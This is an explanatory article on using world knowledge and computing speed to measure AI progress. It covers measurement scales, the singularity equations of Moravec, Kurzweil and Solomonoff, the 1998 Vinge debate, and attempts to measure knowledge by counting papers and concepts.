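# World knowledge and computing speed as measures of AI capability

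## What is being measured, and the terms needed

Researchers and forecasters have used world knowledge and computing speed to describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and to estimate how fast it will continue. Computing speed is the number of operations a computer performs per second or, in some models, the number per second per unit of cost. World knowledge is harder to define. In several mathematical models of technological change, it is a single number, W, which grows as people learn more and in turn makes better computers possible. Forecasters have used both quantities as proxies for what AI can do, which is what most people who ask about AI want to know. They have relied most on computing speed because it is easy to measure and has grown regularly enough to extrapolate.

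### Two meanings of world knowledge

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for "world knowledge" and assumed that each addition to it multiplies the speed of computers. His examples include a faster way to sort a list and a circuit design that fits twice as many components into the same space. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used W in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), but limited it to knowledge of how to design and build computing devices. In both models, W is knowledge held by a whole society.

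A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text of its own. People who test today's language models often use "world knowledge" to mean how many facts about the world a model can state correctly, such as the capital of Kenya or the year a treaty took effect. It is clearer to call this the model's factual knowledge and to keep "world knowledge", or W, for society's know-how.

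A language model's stock of facts and W can change independently. A model that learned the score of every football match since 1950 would hold many more facts, but nobody would be closer to building a faster chip. An engineer who found a way to etch finer circuits and kept it inside the factory would add to W without adding to any language model's stock of facts.

### Inputs, outputs and their units

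AI has inputs and outputs. The inputs include chips, the computing that developers use for a model and the work of researchers. The output is performance on tasks, and "capability" means what a system can do, as shown by that performance. Forecasters are drawn to inputs because they can be counted before the output can be measured. For example, a company that has ordered its chips knows roughly what it will have next year.

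A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, such as adding 2.49 and 1.30. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a machine completes in a second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses when someone gives it a question or a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

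Chip speed is a rate, so it does not by itself determine the total computing used to train a model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The training compute is 1,000 × 10^15 × 10^6, which is 10^24 FLOP. Chips half as fast would reach the same total in about 23 days. Faster chips let the developer finish sooner or make a larger total practical.

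### What different scales let one say

Different kinds of numbers support different claims. The teaching text *Levels of Measurement* recounts that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out four levels of measurement in a 1946 article in *Science*. The nominal scale, on which numbers are only names, matters less here than the other three. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives the numbering of players as an example of a nominal scale.

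Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show that the runner in second place was faster than the runner in third, but not by how much. A hundredth of a second may separate first from second, while a full minute separates second from third.

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which means that a difference of two degrees is the same size anywhere on the scale, whether from 5 to 7 or from 20 to 22. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

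Kilograms form a ratio scale. Zero kilograms means no mass, so ten kilograms is twice as much as five, and the ratio is the same in pounds. A ratio scale needs this kind of zero, which *Introductory Statistics* calls a "rational zero".

Statisticians have disputed this scheme for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to reviving it as a guide for designing statistical software, because they think doing so ignores both the old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. One can accept their objection and still hold that "twice as much" only makes sense on a scale where zero means none.

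FLOP and FLOP/s are on a ratio scale because they count operations, so twice the number means twice the quantity. A model that answers eighty benchmark questions correctly has twice as many correct answers as one that answers forty, but it isn't necessarily twice as capable, since the extra forty questions may have been far harder than the first forty or hardly harder at all. As a measure of capability, the score may support only a ranking, which is one reason researchers have built capability indices that pool results from many benchmarks. A forecaster who argues that AI must be twice as good because chips are twice as fast therefore has a ratio scale for speed but not for capability.

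### Shapes of growth

Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal span of time. In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth follows a formula with a shrinking denominator, such as 10/(10 − t), where t is the time in years. In the table, the exponential column is 2^(t/2), the double exponential column is 2^(2^(t/2) − 1), and all three columns start at 1.

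| Year (t) | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 9.9 | 31 | about 1 billion | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | infinite |
| 12 | 64 | about 9 × 10^18 | no meaningful value |

The hyperbolic column is the smallest of the three for nearly the whole decade, and then it reaches infinity on a definite date. This is called a finite-time singularity. The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double from 1 to 2, two and a half years to double again, then one and a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10. The double exponential column becomes enormous but stays finite at every date.

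A short run of data may not be enough to distinguish these shapes. Moravec remarked that, near its end, one of his own hyperbolic curves might pass for an exponential. The shapes differ in how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X^φ. If φ equals 1, doubling the knowledge doubles its growth rate, and growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, doubling the knowledge more than doubles its growth rate, and X becomes infinite in finite time, as in the hyperbolic column, where φ = 2.

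Sandberg lists nine meanings that writers have given to "technological singularity", and adds that few people, if any, find literally infinite progress plausible. An equation with a singularity can still be useful, because it can fit the present and the near future well. Some factor outside the model then takes over before the date at which the equation reaches infinity, and the equation no longer applies.

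### The debate of September 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for a period of change too strange for people to foresee in any detail, rather than for an infinite quantity. He expected machines of greater-than-human intelligence within a few decades, and this period to follow them. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records a debate on the idea. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment, 13 did so, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

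Vinge argued by analogy that change would be rapid. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try out actions in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still should bring a similar leap. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced this argument to the claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, and tested it against the growth of world product, the total value of what the world's economies produce.

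Hanson found two problems. Growth sped up greatly between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, even though the processors doing the thinking, human brains, ran at the same speed throughout. Over the last century, computer processors became vastly faster, but growth hardly accelerated. Hanson added that anyone who accepted the claim would still have to say how much a given increase in speed raises progress, since Vinge's timing depends on it.

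Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered the same evening. He doubted that Vinge had such a simple relation in mind, and he granted that many things affect progress. His main point was that there might still be too little computing power in the world to show up in the growth figures. He proposed comparing total computer power to total human brainpower, with computers coming to dominate the sum within a few decades.

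Suppose, for illustration, that computers supply a thousandth of the world's thinking and their total power doubles every two years. The next doubling raises the world's thinking by a tenth of one per cent, too little for economists to notice. After ten doublings, or twenty years, computers supply about half of it, and one more doubling raises the total by about half. One would expect growth figures to be unremarkable for a century before computers' share became this large.

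This is a fair answer to Hanson's point about the last century, but it changes the claim. The measure is now the combined power of all computers rather than the speed of a processor, and Finney added the condition that computers acquire ways of solving problems comparable to those people use. Another participant, Alexander Chislenko, showed why that condition matters. If programs can model only the mind of a small insect, a millionfold increase in memory and speed yields many very fast insect minds. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what counted, its growth at the time would give an economy that doubled perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

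### Three tests for a proxy

Hanson and Finney were arguing about a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and that people use in place of the one they care about, their target. A proxy can support a forecast if it meets three conditions:

1. It moves with the target.
2. The relation between them holds over the whole period of the forecast, and not merely over the years that supplied the data.
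3. The target does not move much by other routes.

Processor speed did badly on the first of these in Hanson's comparison, because it rose sharply for decades and economic growth did not follow. That result is specific to the target he chose, the growth of world product. Computing speed might track an AI system's benchmark performance closely while hardly tracking economic growth at all.

A relation can hold for a very long time and then fail, as happened with a population forecast for November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve to some two thousand years of population estimates. The larger the human population had become, the faster it had grown in proportion to its size, and the fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Alice Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that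 the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to fail around 1993. The formula gives roughly 200 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

People's behaviour had changed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Luis Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks this misreads him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, he describes the paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data mislead when a system can regulate itself. On either reading, a good fit to two thousand years of data did not guarantee a good fit over the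 next sixty-six. Finney's reply to Hanson relies on the opposite kind of break, in which a relation too weak to see in the past later becomes strong. The historical record cannot rule that out either.

Hanson's hundred thousand years illustrate the third condition. Growth accelerated with no change in the speed of brains, so it must have had other sources. In one economic model, developed by Michael Kremer and described by Sandberg, larger populations contain more people able to improve technology, and better technology supports larger populations. AI can likewise improve through software. If programmers find a method that gets the same result with half the arithmetic, every existing computer can do more, but a forecaster who tracks only the chips will record no change.

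## The equations that link knowledge to computing speed

Moravec and Kurzweil each modeled progress in computing as a loop of two equations. One equation calculates computing speed from world knowledge, and the other calculates new knowledge from computing speed. Small changes in either equation determine whether growth stays exponential, becomes double exponential or reaches infinity on a definite date.

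Here dW/dt is the rate at which W grows at time t, and exp(W) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power W. The natural logarithm, log, reverses exp, so log(exp(W)) = W.

### Moravec's three cases

Moravec began with V = exp(W), so each extra unit of knowledge multiplies computing speed by e. He chose the units of knowledge and time so that no other constants were needed. He then considered three possibilities for who does the research.

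Suppose first that a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from machines. Then dW/dt = 1, which gives W = t and V = exp(t). This is Moore's law in the loose sense that computing speed doubles regularly (Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip). Speed doubles every 0.69 units of time, because exp(0.69) is about 2. If a doubling takes two years, one unit of time is about 2.9 years.

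Now suppose that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then dW/dt = V = exp(W). Moving the W terms to one side gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides, with t = 0 chosen so that the constant is zero, gives exp(−W) = −t. Since V = exp(W), the solution is V = −1/t. As t rises towards zero, speed grows from 1 at t = −1 to 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite at t = 0.

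Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. In that case dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Long before t = 0, subtracting 1 from exp(−t) hardly matters, so V is almost exactly exp(t), the ordinary Moore's law. Close to t = 0, V is almost exactly −1/t. The table shows all three cases for a two-year doubling time under human research. A speed of 1 means that computers add to knowledge as fast as people do. The column for people alone has no singularity and is there for comparison.

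| Time before the singularity | People alone | Computers alone | People and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 10 years | 0.031 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.71 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 month | 0.97 | 35 | 34 |

Ten years before the singularity, the combined curve is only about 3 per cent above an ordinary Moore's law, a gap too small to detect in historical estimates of computing speed. Computers catch up with people two years before the singularity, which is one doubling time under the old trend. Finney's answer to Hanson also described a contribution that is too small to notice for a long time and then suddenly dominates.

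The equation also assumes that someone has written programs that can do research, a condition that Finney stated explicitly. In the equation, computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their speed, whether or not such programs exist.

### How far the assumptions can be weakened

Moravec himself called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations. If each of ten such innovations doubles a computer's speed, together they multiply it by 1,024. But he conceded that much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. Searching a growing stock of knowledge may also take more and more computing.

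He therefore tried weaker links, such as V = exp(√W) and V = exp(W^(1/4)), and still found a singularity. A general test shows why. If knowledge grows at a rate f(W), a small gain dW takes time dW/f(W), and adding up those times gives the total time to reach any level. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) states that there is a singularity when the total time to reach infinity is finite and growth never stops on the way.

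If computers do all the research and W starts at 0, W reaches infinity in 1 unit of time for V = exp(W), 2 units for V = exp(√W) and 24 units for V = exp(W^(1/4)). All three formulas give a starting speed of 1. Weakening the link this way delays the singularity considerably but doesn't remove it. With V = W, growth is only exponential, so W never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Moravec was surprised by how small a change brought the singularity back. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W, then total computing power is W². With people still contributing, dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t is π/2, or about 1.57.

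Four years later he replaced these examples with a tidier set. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, studied dx/dt = x^a, the same form as the knowledge equation in Sandberg's review. Moravec wrote the exponent as a = (n + 1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent just above 1. Starting from x = 1, dividing by x^a and adding up both sides gives x^(−1/n) = 1 − t/n. Rearranged, this is

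x = (n/(n − t))^n.

The solution reaches infinity at t = n, so the date of the singularity depends heavily on the exponent. If x initially doubles every two years, the singularity is 2.9 years away with an exponent of 2, 29 years away with an exponent of 1.1, and nearly 300 years away with an exponent of 1.01. An estimate of the exponent to the nearest tenth would therefore leave the date almost entirely uncertain.

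Moravec then looked for the fastest growth that would avoid a singularity. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives faster than exponential growth, because the factor in brackets keeps rising. Setting y = log x gives dy/dt = 1 + y, since the growth rate of y is the proportional growth rate of x. The solution is y = exp(t) − 1, so x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential that stays finite at every date. Squaring the bracket changes the equation for y to dy/dt = (1 + y)², and both y and x then reach infinity at t = 1. Adding a further factor to the original equation, a logarithm of the logarithm, gives a triple exponential, still without a singularity. Raising that last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity again.

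### Kurzweil's exponential and double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil modeled computing speed V as proportional to knowledge W, and the growth of knowledge as proportional to computing speed. This gives V = c1W and dW/dt = c2V, where c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W. Doubling knowledge therefore doubles the rate at which it grows, so knowledge grows exponentially as W = W0 exp(c1c2t), where W0 is the initial knowledge. Computing speed also grows exponentially because it is proportional to knowledge.

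Kurzweil's model has no separate term for human researchers. Adding a steady human contribution would speed up the early years, but growth would still become exponential. In Moravec's model, by contrast, the contribution from computers eventually changes the shape of the curve.

Kurzweil believed, however, that the record showed a shrinking doubling time. By his account in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. To explain the acceleration he added N, the resources that people devote to computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially on its own, N = c3 exp(c4t), and that new knowledge depends on the product of N and V. The equation becomes

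dW/dt = c1c2c3 exp(c4t) × W.

The proportional growth rate of W now grows exponentially. Integrating this rate over time gives log W = (c1c2c3/c4) exp(c4t) plus a constant, so W is a double exponential. For example, if spending doubles every ten years and knowledge now doubles every four years, in ten years knowledge will double about every two years, and in twenty years about every year.

Sandberg objected that nothing in the model explains why N should grow at a fixed rate regardless of W. Knowledge of how to build better computers ought to enrich the economy that pays for them. If N responded to W at all, he argued, the finite-time singularity would return. If N is proportional to W, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W², as it did in Moravec's 1999 model, which produced a singularity. Even if N rises only as W^0.1, the exponent in the combined equation is 1.1, and W still becomes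 infinite in finite time.

The objection does not apply if spending responds weakly enough to knowledge. If spending (N) rises only with the logarithm of knowledge (W), the result is Moravec's double exponential. But that response would be very weak, since increasing knowledge from a thousand units to a million would only double spending. Kurzweil's smooth double exponential rests largely on the assumption that knowledge has little or no effect on spending.

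### What Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about

Moravec and Kurzweil discussed these equations with Vinge in correspondence in 2003. Moravec argued that the effects of independent innovations multiply. Kurzweil agreed that innovations generally improve computing speed by a multiple, and called his own equation conservative because it makes speed only proportional to knowledge. If knowledge consists of ten independent innovations that each double speed, an eleventh increases knowledge by a tenth. This doubles computing speed in Moravec's equation but raises it by a tenth in Kurzweil's.

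Kurzweil also treated performance and knowledge separately. Innovations may multiply a computer's performance without knowledge accelerating its own growth to the same degree. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify on theoretical grounds a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to a power greater than 1. He thought a logarithm was easier to defend, and argued by analogy with networks. If the number of people on the internet doubles, the network's value to each of them rises only a little, in line with the logarithm of its size. The total value of a network with n members is then proportional to n × log n, rather than to the n² that the engineer Bob Metcalfe had proposed.

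In 2005 Kurzweil applied this to knowledge and wrote dW/dt = W + W log W. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the solution as exp(exp(t)), which instead solves dW/dt = W log W. The correct solution, starting from W = 1, is exp(exp(t) − 1), which Moravec had found. Both are double exponentials, so the error does not affect Kurzweil's conclusion.

The value of a network to its users may not indicate how fast knowledge produces more knowledge. Ord gives a version closer to research. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Progress is then proportional to A × log A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, since some duplicated effort or a gradual shortage of easy discoveries could push growth out of this narrow band.

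Measuring knowledge differently would not reconcile the two models. Defining knowledge by its effect on computers, as K = exp(W), turns Moravec's link into V = K, which is linear like Kurzweil's. But when computers do the research, the growth equation becomes dK/dt = K², which still produces a singularity. The difference is clearer in terms of speed alone. In Moravec's version, dV/dt = V², so the annual percentage improvement in computers rises in proportion to their speed. In Kurzweil's basic version the percentage is constant, and in his version with spending it rises because spending grows over time. Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about how strongly the speed of computers affects the rate at which they improve.

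Kurzweil's figures show an acceleration spread over a century, which Moravec's equation for people and computers working together cannot produce. If the doubling time under human research is three years, then by the time it has fallen to two, V has reached 0.5 and the singularity is less than five years away. So if Kurzweil's figures are right, something other than computers doing research must have caused most of the acceleration, such as more money or more engineers.

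But the figures do not establish a double exponential either. In a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks by the same factor in each equal period. It might fall from 3 years to 1.7 to 1, and then to seven months. In a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount in each period, from 3 years to 2 to 1, and then to zero. If the three observations are about fifty years apart, both curves match Kurzweil's record to the nearest year. The hyperbolic curve is Moravec's 2003 equation with an exponent of only about 1.03.

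Neither man could therefore use past data to rule out the other's curve. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential mainly because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world" (quoted by Ord). This is a good reason to reject a literal infinity, but not a curve that stops applying before it gets there. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because a shortfall at one level of knowledge can be made up at a higher level that nobody has yet observed.

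### Solomonoff's research community

An older model replaces knowledge with something easier to count. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once a machine could solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Ray Solomonoff worked on the theory of how machines can learn from evidence. His model has a research community of size C, made up of people and machines, and an amount of computing power per dollar, x. Both equal 1 at the start. In Sandberg's notation, where a prime marks a rate of change, the equations are

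C′ = Rx and (log x)′ = AC.

R is the rate of spending on AI. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community. In the first equation, the community grows by as much computing as the money buys. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. The constant A is (log 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of size 1 would double the computing per dollar every four years.

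Combining them takes two steps. The second equation means that x′ = ACx, and since Rx is C′, it follows that Rx′ = ACC′. Adding this up from the starting point gives R(x − 1) = A(C² − 1)/2. Putting that back into the first equation leaves

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes this equation closely related to Moravec's, and C becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. Integrating dC divided by the right-hand side, from C = 1 to infinity, gives the date when this happens. The resulting dates are slightly earlier than those Solomonoff printed and Sandberg repeated.

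| Spending rate R | Printed time to singularity (years) | Recomputed time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The differences are too small to matter for a forecast of this kind. Even cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the increase in computing comes from falling prices.

Solomonoff illustrated the middle row with rough costs. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1 and a singularity 11 years later. He did not expect an actual infinity, but he thought it very likely that the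 community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

In Solomonoff's equations, at R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold. Between the tenfold and hundredfold points, computing per dollar also has to rise about a hundredfold, so its price must halve nearly seven times in little more than a year. Solomonoff named continued price falls as the critical assumption. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote that there was only faith, based on past performance, that more such technologies would be discovered.

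In an afterthought, he noted that his estimate of the brain's hardware cost might be 3 to 10 times too low. He also thought he might have overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community by at least as much. The parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to talk to one another, so a machine with n times the capacity might do far more than n times the science.

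### How quickly the loop can turn

All these equations treat growth as continuous, as if each improvement to a computer immediately helped to design the next. Real improvements arrive in steps, because engineers must design a chip and a factory must make it before anyone can use it for further research. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and shows that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

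Growth at a rate of A² gives a singularity in a continuous equation. If each generation instead lasts a year and adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is roughly a double exponential, but A stays finite after any number of years. The same is true for any finite gain per generation, because only a finite number of year-long generations fit into a finite time. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. The gain per generation then hardly matters, provided that the total gain has no limit.

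Solomonoff's basic idea passes this test in theory. If AI researchers take two years to double computing speed, then work twice as fast and take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. In practice, Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that one loop takes decades for a successor to the machines that now print the finest chip patterns, months for better methods of training a model, and seconds for better software around a finished model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, and he expects their gains to run out quickly. If each generation improves A by a fixed percentage and generation times settle at some minimum, growth speeds up for a while and then becomes exponential again, at a higher rate than before.

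### When the researchers run on their own chips

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if human engineers produce Moore's law, faster engineers should produce a faster one, so it shouldn't be plotted against calendar time, as most writers who extrapolate it do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should balance.

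Suppose researchers run as software on the chips they design, and computing speed doubles after every 18 months of their work. By the calendar, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on, for a total of 36 months. If the researchers move to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the total is about 26 months. The continuous version is Moravec's equation for computers doing all the research, except that W is now the working time the researchers have experienced.

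Calendar time and researchers' working time have so far advanced together, because human brains have run at a constant speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, points out that the record therefore fits two versions of Moore's law equally well, since chips could be improving with either kind of time. Choosing between the versions requires a view about what causes the improvement.

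The same essay distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Yudkowsky guessed that if the chip maker Intel had to work with computers ten years out of date, its doubling time might rise from 18 months to 19. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on such old machines. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many of them together, at a small cost compared with its other spending. Neither had figures from inside the company. But if the engineers ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. By this argument, the effect of faster computers as tools is a poor guide to what would happen if computers did the research.

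Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. The scenario requires robots and sensors that speed up along with the researchers, and chips that have not reached physical limits. Hanson commented that the model also left out what even the simplest growth models usually include. Yudkowsky himself complained that it deals only with faster minds, when better-designed minds might matter more. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes speed from intelligence. If a simulated society and its whole simulated environment speed up together, its members notice no change and make the same decisions, only sooner by an outsider's clock. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a perfect player could not become more intelligent however fast it ran.

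An imaginary critic in Yudkowsky's paper objects to using knowledge as a quantity in the equations. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip each year, the critic says, but "Who measures knowledge?" The critic would rather extend a trend that people can observe than rely on invented quantities, because someone else could invent different ones and get a different answer.

Yudkowsky replies that minds a million times faster than ours would do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds, so it would be strange to expect their next generation of chips to take another 18 calendar months. He compares the critic's method to a mistake in economics that Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but the relation shifted when the US central bank changed its policy, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend that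 depends on how people behave or how fast they think can likewise change when their behavior or speed of thought changes. Yudkowsky concedes that models built on quantities nobody can observe directly are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. He is confident only that faster researchers would improve chips sooner, and does not estimate how much sooner.

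## Why know-how has no natural unit, and what can be measured instead

Measuring world knowledge requires choosing a unit, and nothing about know-how determines which unit to choose. Suppose engineers make one discovery a year and each discovery doubles the speed of computers. Knowledge grows by one unit a year if we count discoveries, but it doubles every year if we measure it by the speed of the computers people can build with it. Both measures are consistent with the same facts, so no further evidence could show that one of them is wrong.

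Computing speed leaves less room for this kind of disagreement, because it is on a ratio scale.

### One history on three scales

Moravec's equations for computers doing all the research also allow different scales for knowledge. Besides W and the rescaled K = exp(W) from the comparison with Kurzweil, one can use T = −exp(−W), which grows at a constant rate.

| Scale for knowledge | Computing speed | Growth of knowledge |
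|---|---|---|
| W | V = exp(W) | dW/dt = exp(W) |
| K = exp(W) | V = K | dK/dt = K² |
| T = −exp(−W) | V = −1/T | dT/dt = 1 |

Every row gives the same speed at any given date. On the T scale, knowledge grows at a steady rate up to the singularity, and all the acceleration comes from the formula for speed. People can therefore accept Moravec's model in full whether they think knowledge is exploding or growing steadily.

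The same redefinition works for any model in which more knowledge always means faster computers. If V = f(W), one can define knowledge as f(W), and speed then equals knowledge by definition. Moravec thought V = exp(W) too optimistic, but nobody can check that equation alone without a measure of W that doesn't depend on computers. The same is true of the growth equation, so without such a measure only the two equations together can be tested.

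### Taking knowledge out of the equations

To find that claim, one can eliminate W. Moravec's model then reduces to dV/dt = V², as before, and Kurzweil's basic model to dV/dt = cV, where c is a constant. If instead V = W^a and dW/dt = V, then dV/dt = aW^(a − 1) × V. Since W = V^(1/a), this becomes

dV/dt = aV^(2 − 1/a).

| Link between speed and knowledge | Equation without W | Yearly percentage improvement in speed |
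|---|---|---|
| V = c1W (Kurzweil) | dV/dt = cV | constant |
| V = W² | dV/dt = 2V^1.5 | rises with the square root of V |
| V = W^10 | dV/dt = 10V^1.9 | rises as V^0.9 |
| V = exp(W) (Moravec) | dV/dt = V² | rises in proportion to V |

In 1999 Moravec saw that a singularity appears somewhere between V = W and V = W², but he found the region between them hard to analyze. The general formula also shows that any a above 1 is enough for a singularity, because it makes the exponent of V greater than 1. Starting from V = 1, speed becomes infinite after 1/(a − 1) units of time, which is 1 unit for a = 2 and 10 units for a = 1.1.

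Anyone with a record of computing speeds could compare it with the last column of the table. Changing the unit of speed would change the constants in these equations but not the exponents. But the equations assume that computers do all the research, while people did nearly all the research behind the existing record. A test on past data therefore needs a second measurement, either of society's knowledge or of the research people did.

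### Counting papers

Scientific papers are the easiest output of research to count. Milojević's *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) cites estimates that the number published annually grows by 5 to 9 per cent a year, doubling every 9 to 15 years. But a count of papers gives a great discovery the same weight as a minor correction to it.

Rescher's law, which Sandberg describes, would make this a serious flaw. Under the law, the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the resources invested in science, while the number of second-rate findings may grow in proportion to those resources. Each tenfold increase in total investment would then multiply the number of second-rate findings by ten but add only a fixed number of first-rate ones. Checking the law would require deciding which findings are first-rate.

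A paper count can also rise because writing papers has become easier. arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, papers that researchers post without waiting for journal review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

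Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who write several articles from one study. Splitting a study into three papers adds two to the count without adding any knowledge. arXiv allows authors to use AI, but it found that many submissions did not meet its standard of advancing their field. By that judgment, the number of papers has grown more than the knowledge in them.

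On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. October's total was still a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two submissions each, that required at least 21,076 people. The monthly total now depends more on how many people submit and less on how much each of them writes, so totals from before and after the cap aren't strictly comparable.

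Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the flow of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare, instead of to how much science people are doing. Avasthi argues that AI tools let a researcher get from a question to a result in days instead of months. By Avasthi's figures, submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Some of that growth may well be new knowledge, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how much came from additional results and how much from thinner papers.

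### Counting concepts, citations and patents

Milojević tried to measure the range of subjects that scientists write about, separately from how many papers they write. The method takes the titles of articles, removes general words such as "study" and "method", and splits the rest into phrases of up to three words. "Mass-energy equivalence" counts as a different concept from "mass" or "energy". The measure is the number of different phrases in a batch of 10,000 phrases, which come from roughly 3,000 articles. The batches have to be the same size because a larger batch would contain more different phrases even if scientists' interests had not widened.

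Milojević applied this to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The periods when the range of concepts widened were not necessarily those of rapid publication. Articles by large teams covered a narrower range of concepts than the same number of articles by small teams. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) repeated the comparison on papers in computational linguistics. The number of papers grew exponentially, while the number of distinct scientific terms per batch grew more slowly.

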